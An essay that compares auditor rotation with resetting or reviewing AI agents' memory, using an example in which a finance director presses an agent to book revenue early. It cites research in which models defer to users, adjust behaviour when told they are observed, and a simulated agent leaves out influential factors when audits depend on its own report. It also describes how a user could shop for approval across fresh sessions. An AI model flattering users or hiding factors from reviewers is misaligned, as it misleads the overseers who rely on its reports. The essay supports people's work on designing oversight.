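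Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Deference is probably another error that models share. In the Meta study, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, which came from five companies. If the teacher copies her profile into another company's assistant to get better advice, she will probably bring some of the problem along. Switching models without copying the profile could still help a lot, because the models' baseline rates of inappropriate agreement differ widely.

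Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and disagreement is more useful. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. A vote could not identify the correct answer, but a lawyer who saw the models disagree would know which statute to look up.

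## Which parts of rotation carry over to AI agents

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, for example by posting entries in a company's ledger. If an agent works for the same finance department for years, the company might want to rotate it like an auditor. But replacing an auditor changes several things at once, and resetting the agent or starting a fresh session reproduces only some of those changes.

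| What rotation does | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Evidence on the AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the stake in future fees | None, because the developer's interest in pleasing customers remains | No direct test |
| Breaks a personal tie | Deleting notes and past chats about the user | Fairly strong, but mostly from invented users |
| Brings a new view | A different model or, to a lesser extent, a fresh session of the same one | Mixed |
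| Makes the incumbent expect a successor's scrutiny | Telling the agent about a later review, or training it on the results of reviews | Weak and inconsistent |
| Loses knowledge of the client | Deleting facts along with opinions | Strong |
| Passes on a file | A handover note, a stored summary or an exported memory | Fairly strong that old conclusions carry over, but from synthetic tests |

### Fees and personal ties

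Rotating auditors can end their stake in a client's fees, but resetting an AI agent's session has no such effect because the session earns no fees. The developer still wants to keep its customers, and the model's training stays the same after a reset.

However, a single client has less influence over an agent than over an auditor. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can take its fees to another firm, which hurts the partner in charge. *Memory in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI does not by default train its models on content from business accounts, so a finance director's annoyance normally cannot change the model's weights.

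The director may still help choose the company's model and may pick an agreeable one. To prevent this, the audit committee that helps choose the auditor could also choose the model that checks the accounts.

An auditor's friendship with a client can survive a change of job, but an agent's closest equivalent is text about the user, and deleting every copy of that text removes the tie.

Text about earlier work can also make a model more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) compared models that checked work after an earlier round of auditing and repair with models that checked it after filler text. The earlier round made the models less likely to call something an error. In two models that reasoned before answering, it cut the rate of wrongly flagging correct work from about 6% by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. Fewer false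 alarms are welcome, but a checker that flags less will usually miss more real errors too. A fresh session would not have this history.

### A new partner or a new firm

A fresh session of the same model resembles a new partner from the same audit firm, because it has the same training and methods as its predecessor but no commitment to the earlier work. The change is probably smaller than with a new partner, since partners differ in temperament and experience, while sessions of one model differ only in context and random variation. Switching to another developer's model is closer to changing firms.

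In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answers, and the model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers, and its accuracy did not improve significantly. Only a reviewer from a different model family produced a significant gain.

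The difference was in which answers the reviewers rejected. The outside reviewer's rejections led to a repair 43% of the time, compared with 15% for self-review. Self-review did little damage mainly because the model ignored most of its mistaken rejections. It changed only 3 of the 18 correct answers it had rejected, and all three became wrong.

This supports the comparison with a new firm, but according to the paper, a reviewer's skill at choosing what to reject comes from its capability, so a weak outside model may not help. In the code review tests, reviews from a weaker model made a stronger model's programs worse.

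Instructions can also change what a reviewer notices. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) cites a 1995 controlled experiment in which human inspectors who followed a set scenario found more faults in software requirements than those who read freely or used a checklist. A company could tell a fresh AI session to look only for revenue recorded in the wrong year, which costs less than buying a second model. The experiment doesn't show whether such instructions would help AI reviewers as much.

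### Expecting a review

Loan officers in Argentina reported bad news more honestly when a handover was near, apparently because they cared about their careers. An AI agent has no career, so a later review can affect its behavior only if its context mentions the review or its training rewarded answers that passed such reviews.

Mentioning a review seems to change how models write. According to *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), models adjusted their style when the prompt described an observer, though less for an AI observer than for a human one. But a model can write more formally whether it approves or refuses a request, so this is not evidence of better decisions. *Prior Audit-Repair Context* also tested prompts that only stated a future obligation, and the effects differed between model families. A company can't assume that telling its agent "a colleague will check this" will make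 it stricter.

How reviewers choose what to check may also matter. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied models that had to report which factors had influenced a decision. When the chance of a check depended on the model's own report, a simulated agent that maximised its score left out factors that had mattered. Giving every factor a minimum chance of being checked restored honest reports. Real language models moved in the same direction over repeated rounds, though the paper treats this only as a sign of the effect's direction.

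Suppose a finance agent must list its reasons for each approval, and reviewers check only those reasons. If the agent leaves out that the director was pressing for a decision, nobody will check whether the pressure mattered. Reviewers would do better to check some approvals at random, regardless of what the agent reported.

The expected review may affect the user more than the agent. The finance director, unlike the agent, has a career to protect, so if he knows that the audit committee will read a second reviewer's report, he has a reason to give the agent the whole contract and not just the helpful clauses. This part of rotation could carry over with little change, because it still influences a person.

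### What the next session inherits

Unlike a new auditor, a new agent session can read a company's contracts and ledgers in minutes, so a reset loses only the knowledge that was stored nowhere except in the agent's memory. Facts that somebody mentioned once in a chat are the most likely to be lost.

A handover note can preserve them, but it can also carry the old bias forward. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that AI auditors reading other agents' reports tended to adopt the conclusion proposed in them. Deleting the one clause that stated the conclusion raised accuracy by 41.2 points where the conclusion was wrong and lowered it by 14.7 points where it was right.

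At those rates, deleting the conclusion helps if it is wrong more than about 26% of the time (14.7 ÷ (41.2 + 14.7)). If only average accuracy matters, an agent that is right nine times in ten should pass its conclusion on. A company that fears one large false entry more than several delays might still delete it. Deleting a correct conclusion reduced accuracy in only one of the two settings tested, and both were synthetic.

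The old session's record of its own history may also be wrong. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a long coding session in which the user said he would return to a shared framework later but had to get away from it that day. The model's reply treated the later return as something to avoid, so a note based on that reply would have recorded the opposite of what the user decided. When Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, none noticed the reversal without help. He took the case from his own sessions and was the only judge of the answers, so it shows only that such errors can happen.

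A safer note would give the source of each item. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat its direct observations differently from claims reported by untrusted sources. The note should present "The machine failed its test on 12 June, according to the test log" and "the director considers the tests a formality" as different kinds of fact.

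Users who change AI providers can take what the old assistant knows about them to the new one. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) describes a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows about them. They then paste the summary into Gemini, Google's assistant. Users can also upload their full chat history. This is like a company changing audit firms and giving the new firm the old one's notes, with a chance to edit them first.

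### A request to book revenue early

Suppose a packaging machine company has an AI agent that must follow accounting law when it approves entries. The agent has helped the finance director for nine months. On 28 December the company delivers a €2 million machine, which the customer may reject if it fails a test in January. The director asks the agent to approve the sale as December revenue, which would let the company meet its profit target.

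A company may record a sale when the customer gains control of the goods. If the company can show objectively that the machine meets the agreed specification, the test is only a formality and recording the sale in December is correct. Otherwise, the company usually has to wait for the test.

The director has often told the agent that these tests are a formality, and eleven of the last twelve machines passed. But those eleven were an older model. The one that failed, in June, was the first of a new model, and the company has just delivered another of these. In September the agent reasonably approved early revenue for one of the older machines, but this time it should wait for the test.

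| Set-up | Has the June result? | Has the director's opinion? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | Yes, if the software retrieves it | Yes | The opinion and the September approval outweigh the June failure |
| Reset | No | Only if he repeats it | The agent lacks the fact that matters |
| Fresh-session review | Only if the finished work mentions it | Only through the finished work | The reviewer adopts the first agent's conclusion |
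| Reviewer with facts but no opinions | Yes | No | Somebody leaves a fact out of the file |

An agent with full memory has all the information it needs to refuse. But the director's remarks about tests are closer in meaning to the request than the June entry about the failure, which is under another customer's name, so the agent may receive his opinion several times without receiving that entry.

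After a reset, a good agent would probably ask how earlier machines had done. The director could truthfully reply that eleven of twelve had passed. The agent would not know to ask which model of machine had failed, and might approve the entry without deferring to him at all.

In a fresh-session review, the reviewer sees the proposed entry and the first agent's memo supporting it. If the memo concludes that the test is a formality, the reviewer may well accept that. If the file also includes the contract, the reviewer can at least see that the customer has a right to reject the machine.

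The reviewer with facts but no opinions gets the contract, the delivery record, the results for all twelve machines with their model numbers, and the September entry without the reasons for it. It can see that the only comparable machine failed. This set-up looks the most reliable of the four, but that prediction is based on experiments with other tasks, and nobody seems to have run this experiment.

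If the director assembles the file, he can leave out the June result, so the records should come straight from the company's own systems. Separating facts from opinions is also hard. The director's remark that "engineering has fixed the June fault" favours his case, but it may be true, and that would matter. The person or software preparing the file should replace the remark with the engineers' report or mark it as unverified.

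### Who controls the reset

All four set-ups assume that the director accepts the first answer, but he could open new chats until one agrees with him. Suppose a fresh session has a 20% chance of wrongly approving this entry. If he asks the same question in five separate sessions, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten sessions it is 89%. He can raise the chance further by rewording the request each time.

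An audit client can't waive rotation, because the rule protects investors rather than the managers who would like to keep the auditor. But if the teacher from the earlier examples keeps asking her assistant until it tells her that her plan is sound, she bears most of the consequences herself, so it is reasonable to let her control the reset. If the finance director did the same, his investors would bear the consequences, so that reason doesn't apply to him.

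Auditing has rules that make opinion shopping harder. Under the PCAOB's *AS 6105*, an accountant who advises another auditor's client on a specific transaction should consult that auditor, with the managers' permission, and can then learn whether the auditor has already reached a different conclusion. An accountant should not write a report on a hypothetical transaction, partly because the accountant cannot know whether the company's own auditor has disagreed. If the company replaces its auditor, it must disclose the change in a public filing, which is mentioned in the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*.

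These rules allow second opinions but make it harder to hide the first one. A fresh session makes hiding it easier, because it normally has no record of an earlier refusal. The teacher could get a franker answer by presenting her plan as somebody else's, but the director could do the same to hide the refusal and the company's history.

A company could get the benefits of both by splitting the review into two steps. The fresh session would record its own judgement before seeing the first agent's answer, and would then have to explain any difference between them. The company's software would have to pass on the first answer, because the director has no reason to.

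Users have a good deal of control over the main assistants' memory. The makers describe the options in OpenAI's pages, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and a Microsoft guide to memory in Copilot, its workplace assistant, which is still in preview.

| Assistant | What a user can do | What an employer can do |
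|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn memory off, delete notes, or open a temporary chat | Manage memory settings and permissions |
| Claude | Pause or reset memory, or open an incognito chat | Allow memory, or turn it off and delete every member's notes |
| Copilot | Turn memory off or delete saved notes | Turn memory off, or search and delete notes |
| Gemini | Edit, delete or turn off saved information | Block temporary chats and the deletion of chats |

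Some of these resets are less complete than they look. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use stored memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete old chats, and the software may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. To remove one fact, a user has to delete the saved note, the chat where the fact first came up and any other source that contains it. In Claude, deleting a chat does not delete the notes made from it.

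Employers have fewer controls than an audit regulator would want. According to Microsoft's guide, administrators can't restrict what Copilot stores or set a retention period for its memory, and the audit log doesn't record changes to memory. Anthropic doesn't log individual members' edits to Claude's memory either, and owners can't view or edit a member's notes. A finance director could therefore delete the note about the June failure without the deletion appearing in those logs.

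His repeated chats would be easier to find. Owners can still get Claude's incognito chats through data exports, and administrators can search Copilot's temporary chats as they would ordinary ones. Employers that use Gemini can also block temporary chats, which are on by default (Google, *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations*, 2026). But someone has to look for the chats, whereas the SEC's disclosure rule requires companies to tell investors about a change of auditor whether or not the investors suspected anything.

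### Fixed or selective resets

Like mandatory rotation, a fixed reset happens on a set date. It deletes all of an agent's memory, while a selective reset deletes only the notes that seem harmful.

The best argument for a fixed reset is that nobody has to decide what to delete. The director would be biased in choosing, and software is poor at telling harmful notes from useful ones. An outside inspector could confirm a fixed reset by checking a date, but would have to read every note to judge a selective reset.

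Even true and relevant notes can mislead a model. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested models with only such notes, and accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the note. The test was probably small, since the scores on its three question sets were all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 questions each. Still, a rule that keeps facts and removes opinions would not have prevented these errors. For example, a note that the user is a cardiologist may be true, but it should not decide which treatment suits a particular patient.

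The best argument against fixed resets is that a note can do harm as soon as the software stores it. With a reset every 90 days, a harmful note created at a random time would last 45 days on average, and the director needs only one approval in that time.

A fixed reset date also helps anyone who wants to get around a refusal. If the agent rejects an entry on 29 September and its memory is erased on 1 October, the director can ask again after the reset. The reset erases the objection along with the flattery, and possibly the only record of the June failure. The director can also paste his own summary of the past nine months into the empty memory.

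Some evidence supports deleting selectively. Xiang and colleagues found that when a user's preference had changed, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time if Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, but 26% if it retrieved both. The two groups contained different questions, so part of the gap may have another cause. Removing outdated notes is also easier than judging opinions, because the newer note shows which one is outdated.

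Ning and colleagues propose keeping the notes but limiting what each may influence. A model imagines various tasks and works out how a note could mislead in them. It then writes instructions for the task at hand, such as using the cardiologist's profession to choose vocabulary but not treatment, and answers within those limits. On the demanding sycophancy cases in PersistBench, the method cut the failure rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from about 80% to about 54%, averaged over five memory systems. On a separate test of personal advice, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, by 4 to 9 points with three of the five systems.

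The case against fixed reset dates seems stronger for the finance agent, because a company can use a fresh reviewer for certain decisions instead. The agent could keep its memory for everyday work, while a reviewer that has not seen the director's opinions checks every entry above, say, €100,000. The company would keep the full record where neither the director nor the agent could change it. The director might split a sale into smaller entries to avoid review, so the reviewer should also check a random share of entries below the limit.
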